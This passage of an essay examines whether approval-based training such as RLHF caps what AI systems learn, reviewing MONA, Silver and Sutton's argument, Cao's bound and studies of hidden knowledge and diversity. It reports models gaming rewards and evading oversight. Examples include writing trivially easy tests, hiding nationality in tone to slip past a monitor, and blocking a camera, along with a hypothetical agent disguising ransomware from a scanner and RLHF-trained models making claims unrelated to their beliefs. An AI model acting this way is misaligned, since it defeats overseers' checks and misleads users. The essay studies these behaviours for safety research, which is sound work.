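where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are later rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. This is how a system can learn a long plan that nobody taught it, including a plan to cheat. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards and maximises

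r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but each step has to look worthwhile to the overseer. A step that prepares a later cheat earns no credit for the cheat's success.

The team compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got one reward for writing valid and correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but far too easy, such as a set that all had the same answer. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the team had kept back. With MONA the measured reward was lower and the programs were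 better. (The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.)

In the second task, the model rewrote an invented loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team designed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

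With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided mentioning nationality but learned to convey it through tone. In one rewrite, it said that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but for an English applicant with the same finances, it stressed that she had very little disposable income. When the team changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed. With MONA, nationality made no difference, and the model did about as well as possible without that information.

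The third task was a simple grid game where an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera and score with both blocks. The MONA agent didn't learn this. When the team made the overseer's estimates less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with very inaccurate estimates, some settings gave good performance without cheating.

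In a variation on the loan task, the team based approval on consequences. A frozen model, which training no longer changed, made a loan decision from each rewritten application, and the quality of that decision determined the approval. The cheating came back, with the model being trained learning to signal nationality through the tone of its text, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. MONA therefore depends on prejudgement, which Silver and Sutton want to replace.

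Farquhar and colleagues contrast MONA with a proposal by Liang and colleagues, also from 2025, to show overseers a simulated outcome before they rate an action. Seeing the outcome can help overseers catch answers that flatter the user, which MONA can't prevent because flattery takes only one step. But it could also lead them to reward a longer plan that cheats to produce a good-looking outcome.

### Whether the safety is worth the cost

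MONA deliberately limits what a system can discover. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with it. They think MONA could still produce systems that outperform people, since people can recognise some good plans they couldn't have come up with. But they advised against using it to train the systems of January 2025, because they thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify limiting what they could discover. That reasoning has become less convincing since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

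Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how well the reward measures what people want. In Go, players want to win, and the rules define winning exactly. A surprising move that wins is a good move, so training on human approval would give up brilliant moves and gain almost nothing. Profit is a much less complete measure of what people want. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to make money and discovers that it can send ransomware. Ordinary reinforcement learning against a scanner that catches malicious code might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this unless the overseer thought compressing the code was useful. A developer could reasonably give up some excellent business plans to avoid training an agent to evade the scanner.

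How much a system loses by relying on approval also depends on how much its overseer can foresee. The relevant check in the loan task was simple, but choosing between research methods is much harder, and the experts in Wen and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance. A research system that relied on such judgements for approval would get almost random guidance on which method to pursue. It would be unlikely to carry out a long, incomprehensible plan, but it would also lose much of what makes automated research attractive.

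Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the approval used in MONA. The strictest is to reward an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task in their own way. A less strict rule, which the main experiments used, is to reward an action that the overseer thinks will be useful when the agent continues the task. The overseer could also consult a prediction market or a research team, or try the plan in a simulator. If the overseer watched the real outcome and rewarded the agent accordingly, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning and offer no protection.

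A forecaster trained on past research results would fall somewhere in the middle of this range. It might predict success better than an expert, but it might also predict that a cheat would succeed. Farquhar and colleagues raise this problem for prediction markets. Traders who noticed nationality hidden in a loan summary would correctly expect a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why they expected it.

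The limit should matter less where people can test an idea easily and safely. An overseer who doubts that a method will work can still approve of a small experiment, because the result would be useful to know. MONA allows the overseer to consider that result when judging the next step, as long as the result doesn't change the reward for the step that produced it. Top players thought AlphaGo's move was a blunder at first, and understood it after the game. A system that needed their approval could have learned to play such moves later, but only if someone had been willing to try one that looked like a mistake.

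## The argument that approval sets a ceiling

MONA is designed to trade some discovery for safety. Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that ordinary approval training also sacrifices discovery. They write that relying on human prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because an agent can't discover a better strategy that its rater underappreciates.

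The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards the system only for what its judges rate highly.
2. Judges would give low ratings to some truths and good methods, or can't tell them from errors.
3. A system can't acquire what its training doesn't reward.
4. So approval training caps what the system can learn.

Suppose a developer in 1980 had trained an AI medical assistant on doctors' ratings. Most doctors at the time blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. A bacterium turned out to cause most ulcers, but nearly every rater would have given poor marks to an answer that suggested an infection. Training would then have made the assistant less likely to suggest it.

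The second premise covers two failures with different effects. If doctors find the idea of an infection absurd, they give that explanation low marks, and training pushes the assistant away from the truth. If they can't tell which of two explanations is right, they give both about the same marks on average, so the reward favours neither and the assistant tends to keep giving whichever one pretraining made more likely.

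These premises support something more like a set of blind spots than a ceiling. The assistant could be wrong about ulcers and still read X-rays better than any of its raters, if they could recognise a good reading when they saw one. Silver and Sutton's passage on prejudgement describes blind spots, but later in the essay they drop the word "usually" and write that reinforcement learning centred on humans leaves agents unable to go beyond existing human knowledge. That would follow only if people underrated every idea they didn't already have, but mathematicians regularly accept proofs they couldn't have found.

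### Whether approval is the only reward

The first premise fits the chatbots of 2022 to 2024 best. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check", in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Karpathy also thought nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards working for language models on open-ended tasks at scale.

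Developers have since added verifiable rewards on a large scale, as DeepSeek did with R1. The premise, taken literally, is false of any model trained that way, but it still holds for many individual questions. If someone asks why the Roman Republic fell, no program can check the answer, so the reward depends on what people consider a good answer.

Silver and Sutton also object that RLHF substitutes human experts' judgments for the *value function* that reinforcement learning systems traditionally use to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. A Go program might estimate that a certain position gives it a 40% chance of winning. If it reaches that position in a thousand games and wins 600 of them, the estimate rises. In RLHF, an expert who wrongly thinks the position is bad gives it a low rating, and later results don't correct that rating unless the developer arranges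 for them to.

The first premise is false for a particular question if the system gets a reward for that question from another source. For ulcers, the source could be patients' recovery after taking antibiotics. Silver and Sutton want developers to add rewards like this while keeping people in the process. In one of their proposed schemes, a user asks for help getting fitter, and a reward function combines measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the developer's software uses those reports to adjust which measurements count and how much. Human feedback is still the top-level goal, but most of the training signal comes from the measurements.

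### Whether judges miss good ideas

History strongly supports the second premise. Silver and Sutton consider an agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of earlier eras. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and a thousand years ago in terms of God. Three hundred years ago it would have used Newton's mechanics, and fifty years ago quantum mechanics. Today's experts are very unlikely to be the first with nothing important left to correct.

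The later stages of this example are weaker evidence against training on approval than the earlier ones. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, and physicists still use quantum mechanics. A physicist in 1726 would have approved mostly good answers about falling bodies, although she would have marked down relativity. Experts can therefore be seriously wrong about some things, and a model could still learn a great deal from their approval.

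Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, notes that chess players have called the style of the board-game program AlphaZero "alien", though its strange moves often turn out to be brilliant. It is a reasonable guess that raters would have marked down these moves, as well as AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move, but nobody collected the ratings.

The second premise also requires errors that raters share. If raters are merely careless, many of their mistakes cancel out. For example, if 55% of them prefer the correct answer, the reward model's best fit gives that answer a reward about 0.2 higher than the wrong one, and training still pushes the system towards the truth.

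Rodemann and colleagues use survey statistics to explain how such errors arise. A developer may draw raters from a different population than the one it cares about. People who agree to rate answers may differ from people who refuse. Those who take part may agree with whatever a question suggests, or favour the first or last item on a list. Collecting more ratings does not reduce any of these biases. A developer can deal with some of them easily, for instance by showing the two answers in random order. Such fixes would not have helped the doctors of 1980, because they had learned the same theory of ulcers.

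Another kind of shared error arises when the system people are judging changes their answers. Rodemann and colleagues call this *reflexivity*. Raters who have read a chatbot's answers for a year may come to expect answers of that kind. If the assistant of 1980 kept telling doctors about stress, their later ratings would be less independent than their first.

A good refutation of the second premise would show that judges can recognise good answers even when the answers are surprising, perhaps with more time or help from tools, and in difficult cases as well as easy ones. The experts who compared research methods guessed almost at random, which is not encouraging, though they hadn't seen any results.

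### The comparison with the anthropic principle

Rodemann and colleagues think that choosing better raters wouldn't solve the problem. They argue that scientists who study what is useful to people miss structure in nature that isn't useful. Some theorists of evolution hold that people can't even perceive such structure. An AI system fitted to human preferences would inherit this *anthropocentric bias*.

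They compare the bias to the *anthropic principle* in physics. Physicists can only observe a universe that allows observers to exist, which is called an *observation selection effect*. For example, the electron's charge appears to be finely tuned for life, but if it had been unsuitable, nobody would have been around to measure it. Bostrom proposed that people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in some group, which he called a reference class.

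Rodemann and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma for approval training. If the reference class covers every environment in which an AI system might work, human raters are a biased sample of it. If it covers only human concerns, we can hardly expect the system to generalise beyond them. They conclude that observation alone can't solve the problem and that developers have to add their own assumptions and state them in advance.

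The analogy is too weak to support the argument. Bostrom's rule is about how an observer should reason about being one observer among many. Environments aren't observers, so a group of raters can't violate the rule by failing to represent them. Without the rule, the dilemma is a familiar sampling problem: a researcher surveys one population and draws conclusions about something else.

Ordinary sampling problems also have remedies that the cosmic one lacks. A pollster who surveys people in an airport will underestimate how many are afraid of flying, but she can fix this by going to a railway station. A physicist can't visit a universe without observers. Approval training is usually more like the poll, because a developer can recruit different raters or give them instruments that detect what people can't see. Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that statistics offers sound remedies for many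 of the biases they list, although those remedies usually require assumptions about the population.

Whether the ratings are biased also depends on their use. People are the right population to ask if a developer wants to know what people prefer, but treating those preferences as evidence about bacteria or electrons introduces a bias. If dependence on humans were itself the problem, it would also affect the text used in pretraining, which people wrote, and the principles that Rodemann and colleagues would rather use, which people would write. Rodemann and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that any alignment to humans will bias a system away from other entities in nature.

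Their worry about scientific discovery is more convincing when scientists train a model on data and then examine it to learn about the world. Suppose researchers had trained a model on the records of ulcer patients to see which factors predicted the disease. If a developer then adjusted the model to suit doctors' opinions, an apparent link with stress might reflect the doctors' views instead of the patients' records. Rodemann and colleagues warn that any form of alignment could confound a model's variables in this way. The researchers could avoid the problem by studying a copy of the model from before the adjustment, but only if the developer had kept one and let them use it.

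Rodemann and colleagues also describe an experiment, but it isn't evidence against training on approval. It compared two methods of choosing each word in text from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. One method, DoubleExp, produced text statistically closer to human writing, scoring 87.2 against 82.8 on a measure of similarity. The other, contrastive search, scored higher on a formula for coherence and variety, at 89.7 against 82.2. When people compared the results, 66% preferred contrastive search for coherence and 59% for fluency.

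Rodemann and colleagues take this as evidence that stated principles work better than fitting a system to observed human behaviour, but human judges confirmed the formula's choice. The experiment is a reason not to imitate human writing too closely, and it suggests that asking people which text is better is fairly reliable. The sizes of these gaps have little bearing on current models, which write far better than GPT-2 XL, but imitating people is still different from pleasing them.

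Rodemann and colleagues still don't reject alignment as such, though they call giving it up altogether a reasonable position, especially for a system whose purpose is scientific inference. They warn that abandoning empirical alignment entirely might produce models that fail to serve people's needs. They compare their position to that of Moses Maimonides, a twelfth-century Jewish scholar who denied that humans were the centre of creation but kept his faith.

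### Whether a system can learn what nobody rewards

The way reinforcement learning works supports the third premise. A model can't be rewarded for an answer it never gives, and it gives an answer less often if that answer always receives a low reward. The assistant of 1980 might eventually stop suggesting infections, and then no doctor would follow the suggestion and find out that it was right. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without grounding in real-world data will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

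But models learn from more than rewards. Raters don't score the text that a model reads in pretraining, and a deployed system can read new documents or measurements. For example, the assistant's raters might know nothing about stomach bacteria but reward careful summaries of laboratory reports. If the assistant then read thousands of reports, many of which mentioned the same curved bacteria in ulcer patients, it could use the method it learned from approval to notice the pattern in the reports, even though nobody had rewarded it for a theory of ulcers.

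Human science works in a similar way. Scientists depend on the approval of journals, funders and colleagues, yet over the centuries they replaced the ideas in Silver and Sutton's example. They could do so because experiments could change their judges' minds. Silver and Sutton are right that this progress required contact with the world, but that contact came through evidence. It doesn't follow that the reward must also come from the world.

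This reply works best when the judges respect evidence. If the doctors had marked down every mention of bacteria, including accurate summaries of the reports, training would have taught the assistant to leave bacteria out of its answers. It is an empirical question whether training would also have stopped the assistant from representing that information internally. If an approval-trained model still represented truths that its raters had consistently penalised, that would refute the third premise, at least as a claim about knowledge.

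Since the essay, Silver and Sutton have mostly criticised learning from humans in general. In an April 2025 podcast that Kahn quotes, Silver said that going beyond human knowledge will require AI systems to "figure things out for themselves". That September, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a system what humans already know doesn't answer AI's deepest question, which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself (Harris, 2025, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*). In an interview the same month, Sutton argued that large language models are a dead end (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025, *Richard Sutton*).

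Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose plans are more radical than the essay's. A June 2026 press release, Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, describes a system that would learn everything from its own experience "without relying on human data". The essay had proposed building on existing foundations and using a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of independent learning.

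If human data is the obstacle, pretraining limits models as much as approval does, and replacing the raters with instruments would solve only part of the problem. The recent statements are therefore weak support for the argument about approval in particular. Someone could accept everything Silver said in Heidelberg and still think that raters add no restrictions beyond those human text has already imposed.

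Silver accepts that some situations call for judgement in advance. At a panel in Heidelberg, the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described using reinforcement learning to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, where a mistake could melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that trial and error belongs in areas where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them to avoid big ones. Elsewhere, somebody has to decide whether an action is worth trying before anyone knows how it will turn out.

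### A formal limit on what feedback conveys

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a preprint by an independent researcher, gives a mathematical version of the ceiling. Cao treats a person giving feedback as a communication channel with a limited capacity, and derives a minimum for the average loss of any system that learns what the person wants through that channel:

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

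If the right-hand side is negative, the minimum is zero.

Suppose a customer wants one of M paint colours, all equally likely, and a system has to choose the paint. *Risk* is the customer's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right colour can still cause a loss of up to ε, perhaps because the match isn't perfect. Any other colour causes a loss of at least ε + Δ, so a wrong choice is at least Δ worse. The capacity, C, is the average amount of information that the feedback can carry about the colour the customer wants.

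In Cao's model, the customer gives feedback by first forming a judgement and then expressing it, and C is the smaller of the two stages' capacities. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, however carefully the customer forms the judgement.

With 1,024 colours, a capacity of 4 bits, ε = 0 and Δ = 1, log M is 10 and log 2 is 1 in base 2, so the floor is 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5. Risk here is the probability of choosing the wrong colour, so the system must be wrong at least half the time. A capacity of 1 bit would raise the floor to 0.8, and 9 bits would lower it to zero.

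Cao derives the floor from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the uncertainty left after a message to how often a guess must be wrong. In this example, a customer could come very close to the floor by giving the right colour code half the time and a random wrong code the other half. These codes carry almost exactly 4 bits on average. A system that always uses the code it is given is wrong half the time, and no other way of using a single code would do better.

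Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound on risk that depends on the same capacity. With 4 bits, though, capacity alone guarantees only that the risk will exceed the training error by no more than about 1.18. This rules nothing out, because the loss can't be greater than 1.

The floor concerns information about what people want. A system could know all of chemistry and still not know which colour the customer wants. If the 1,024 targets were instead rival scientific theories, and the feedback were experts' verdicts on them, the theorem would limit how well a system could pick the true theory from those verdicts alone.

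That condition is very strong, because it means that only the feedback gives the system any information about the target. A real paint system might also have a photograph of the room and a record of the customer's past purchases. If these left only 32 equally likely colours, log M would fall to 5, and 4 bits of feedback would lower the floor to zero. A system investigating ulcers would have medical records and laboratory results. Because Cao's theorem excludes such information, it can't establish the third premise.

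Cao also concludes that collecting more labels can't lower the floor, because each judgement in the model has a new target. It is as if every customer described one colour and then left. Even ten thousand other customers' descriptions wouldn't reveal what a given customer wants.

Repeated judgements of a single target can overcome the limit. If the same customer gives two descriptions that each add 4 bits of new information, the total is 8 bits and the floor on the error rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A third brings the floor to zero. These are best cases, because later descriptions usually repeat some of the earlier information. But if the customer who is right half the time makes a new, independent mistake whenever they are wrong, a system that picks the most frequent of ten codes will be wrong only about 1% of the time.

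Approval training involves both kinds of target. A general preference for accurate answers stays much the same across tens of thousands of comparisons, so a system has many chances to learn it. What one user wants from an unusual request may come up only once, and the floor better describes the difficulty in that case.

Cao suggests that the limit might also help explain sycophancy. Once a system has learned everything the ratings reveal about what people want, further training can only teach it the quirks of the ratings, such as the raters' weakness for compliments. Cao presents this as consistent with other researchers' reports of flattery and reward hacking. The explanation is plausible, but those reports don't show that the systems had already learned everything useful from their feedback.

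Repetition doesn't help when the mistakes are always the same. If the customer has misremembered the colour and gives the same wrong code ten times, the last nine add nothing. The doctors of 1980 mostly shared the same mistake, so polling more of them would have revealed little about the cause of ulcers. A system that could examine samples from patients' stomachs would have had new evidence and might have identified the bacterium, even if its raters then marked it down for saying so.

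## Whether approval training changes what a model knows or only what it says

Low marks from doctors would have made the assistant of 1980 less likely to mention a bacterium, but that isn't enough to establish the third premise of the ceiling argument, that a system can't acquire what its training doesn't reward. Language models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, before anyone rates their answers, so for them the premise mostly depends on whether approval training destroys knowledge they already have.

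### How a reward changes the odds

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model tries to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the base model)

where β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Developers usually measure it from a fine-tuned model instead of the base model, but the mathematics is the same.

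Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the ideal result of this training. For each answer,

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same calculation as Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, with the reward in place of the evidence. If the raters are wrong, the model updates on bad evidence.

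Suppose the wing question has only two possible answers. The base model gives the correct account of lift with probability 0.6 and the story of the rejoining air with probability 0.4. Raters prefer the story, so the reward model scores it 1 point higher. With β at 0.5, the story's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, which raises it from 0.4 to 2.96. The correct account's weight stays at 0.6. Dividing by the total of 3.56 gives the correct account a new probability of about 0.17, down from 0.6.

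A smaller β makes this worse. At 0.1, the correct account would come up less than once in 10,000 answers. But no finite reward can reduce its probability to zero, and anyone who knew the rewards could divide out their effect to recover the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In this idealised case, approval training limits what the model says but leaves its original ranking of the answers intact.

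An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because zero times any finite number is zero. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, note that if people give some answers that the starting model never would, no finite reward can recover them. This apparent limit on discovery comes from the starting model, so it would apply just as much if the raters were infallible. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula for verifiable rewards, so in theory replacing raters with a program wouldn't remove the limit, though practice may differ.

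Real language models rarely, if ever, give an answer a probability of exactly zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the base model gives every possible answer some chance. If an answer starts at one in a million and earns a reward 5 higher than any other answer, the formula raises its probability to about 2% when β is 0.5. In practice, the answer may never appear during training, since a run that sampled 100,000 answers to the question would have only about a 10% chance of producing it.

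The formula also assumes that there is a penalty and that training reaches the ideal result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that when β is zero, the objective makes no reference to the base model, which allows *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training wipes out old abilities. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the story every time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reported that explicit penalties often changed little compared with stopping the training early. The length of training may therefore matter as much as the penalty, and reinforcement learning has become longer since 2023.

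### The guarded diamond

The formula describes a model's answers, but a model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of extracting such information *eliciting latent knowledge* and explained it with a story about a diamond.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner watches through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible action. To do this well, it needs an internal model of what is happening in the vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, so the owner still sees a diamond. The system's internal model may well include the thief and the picture, but the owner could not learn this from the predicted video.

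The owner could train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct. The system could earn that reward either by consulting its internal model of the vault and translating it into words, or by working out what a person watching the video would believe and saying that.

Suppose the owner uses 10,000 training cases and has each one checked so carefully that the human verdict is always right. Both methods of answering then earn full reward, so the reward does not favour the first. The two methods give different answers only when the video fools people, in which case the second reports that the diamond is safe. If any such cases slip into the training data, approval favours the second method, even though its answer is wrong.

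Removing raters' mistakes from the training data would stop approval from rewarding false reports, but it wouldn't guarantee true reports in cases that people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to get true reports in those cases, including favouring simpler or faster ways of answering, and for each they found a conceivable situation in which it could fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their failure to find one doesn't show that real systems usually learn to answer as a person would.

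The diamond story assumes that the system knows about the thief, so it describes a limit on what the system reports. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models know things that approval training has stopped them from saying.

### Exam scores and confidence

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the same multiple-choice exam questions before and after approval training, and reported in 2023 that its average score was almost unchanged. If the training had erased much of what GPT-4 knew, the score should have dropped.

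GPT-4's *calibration* got worse after approval training. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 came close to this before the training but not after.

Under the reweighting formula, this can happen without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.6 on each of a hundred questions, and that answer is right on 60 of them. The raters don't know the right answers, but they give the model's most likely answers a reward 1 point higher than the rest because those sound more familiar. With β at 0.5, training raises the probability of those answers to about 0.92. The model still picks the same answers and is still right on 60, but its probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty accurately. This limits what the model reports, and an engineer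 who knew about the shift could correct for it.

Results since GPT-4 are less clear-cut. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites further work in which calibration worsens during training, and a 2026 comparison in which base models did better than their trained versions on reasoning benchmarks. Outsiders can't run such comparisons on most commercial models, because the developers don't release the base versions.

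### Answers that a model recognises but doesn't give

A multiple-choice exam tests recognition, because the right answer is among the options. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model can recognise internally but doesn't express. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and define the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

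A candidate answer can be scored from outside or inside the model. The study's outside scores are the probability that the model would produce the answer and the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Its inside score comes from a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the model as it processes a question and a candidate answer. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the inside score ranks answers better than any outside score.

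One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's small open model Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the classifier did so in all eight.

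The team used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers to each from three small models. On average, measured knowledge was 40% higher with the inside score than with the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

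The classifier could hardly have supplied these facts itself, because it learned from other questions, which wouldn't have revealed who makes the B58. It also had to rank different answers to the same question, so detecting the model's general uncertainty wouldn't have been enough.

This is strong evidence of a limit on what models report, and the limit persisted even when the models were asked a thousand times. But it doesn't show that approval training causes the limit. All three models had been through training after pretraining, and Gekhman and colleagues didn't test their base versions, which might fail to report just as much. The result does mean that if a model stops giving an answer after approval training, that alone is no reason to think it has lost the fact.

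### Claims that come apart from beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of approval because it compares models before and after RLHF. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In the experiment, an assistant helps a user shop online for a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The assistant has private information about the cheapest product, which shows that the product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the question open.

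The RLHF rewarded immediate user satisfaction. These are the rates at which Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The matter is open | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused, the team also estimated what it believed. They put the same matter to it as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it gave to each option. They then calculated

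index = 1 − |correlation between beliefs and claims|

A model that always claims what it believes has a correlation of 1 and an index of 0. A consistent liar has a correlation of −1 but also an index of 0, because it still has to keep track of the truth. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs has an index of 1. After RLHF, the index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model was more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

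Approval training clearly limited what the models reported here, but they still had the information and gave it when asked in the right way. The assistant had that information in front of it during the conversation, so there was little for it to forget. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to facts from pretraining when raters penalise them for months. It also used small models and measured their beliefs through their answers, in a format perhaps too unlike the shop conversations for the training to affect those answers much.

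### Lost variety

Approval training may also remove answers that nobody considers false. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding from Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Verbalized Sampling technique in 2025. When two answers are equally correct, raters tend to prefer the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias*. A reward model that predicted raters' preferences perfectly would have the same bias.

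Put into the reweighting formula, even a mild bias has a large effect. Suppose the reward for typicality is α times the logarithm of an answer's old probability. The new probability is then proportional to

(old probability)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If α is twice β, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, even though no rater thought the first joke was funnier.

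*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how repetitive current models are. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real users, drew 50 answers to each from every model, and turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models produced the same one.

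Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. When the team compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity. Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be.

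The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5% of 750 answers. They also found many rarer images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

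Neither study gives much evidence about approval. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare models with their own base versions, so they leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, alignment or something else. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on examples doesn't always reduce variety and can make a model's output more varied than the text it is meant to match.

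Prompting experiments give better evidence on whether the missing variety is still in the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and picks one from the list at random. For example, someone might ask for five jokes about coffee at once instead of one joke five times. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once without probabilities worked about as well or better. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably raised the measured variety.

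If a change of wording brings the rarer answers back, training hasn't erased them, and their loss is another limit on what the model says rather than what it knows. The loss could still help limit what the model discovers, because raters can't approve of a better comparison if the model always compares time to a river.

### Predicting what people do

Tests in which models predict human behaviour are harder to reconcile with the view that knowledge survives approval training. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with versions that had been trained further, usually by fine-tuning and then training on preferences. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games of bargaining, negotiation, persuasion and repeated cooperation. The team took the probability each model gave to "accept" or "reject" at each decision and measured how well these probabilities correlated with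 what people did.

The base model won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. But when people made a single choice with no history, trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-off games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The result also switched within bargaining games, where trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round and base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onward.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters approve of cooperative, fair behaviour, so the trained models predict the behaviour people endorse. This works for a simple choice in which people roughly follow textbook theory. After a few rounds, people start to retaliate and bluff, and base models predict them better because their training text contains many examples of both. The researchers conclude that the trained models keep the relevant knowledge, because a model that had forgotten things would do worse on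 every task.

That argument rules out general damage, but training could have harmed the model's knowledge of grudges and not of lotteries. Shapira and colleagues also asked the models directly to predict what a human would do, and the base models still won by 105 to 3 on bargaining and negotiation. If the knowledge is preserved, a plain request doesn't retrieve it. A classifier like the one Gekhman and colleagues used might settle whether the model still has it. Until someone tries that, the result shows only that training limits what the model reports, though it may also limit what the model knows.

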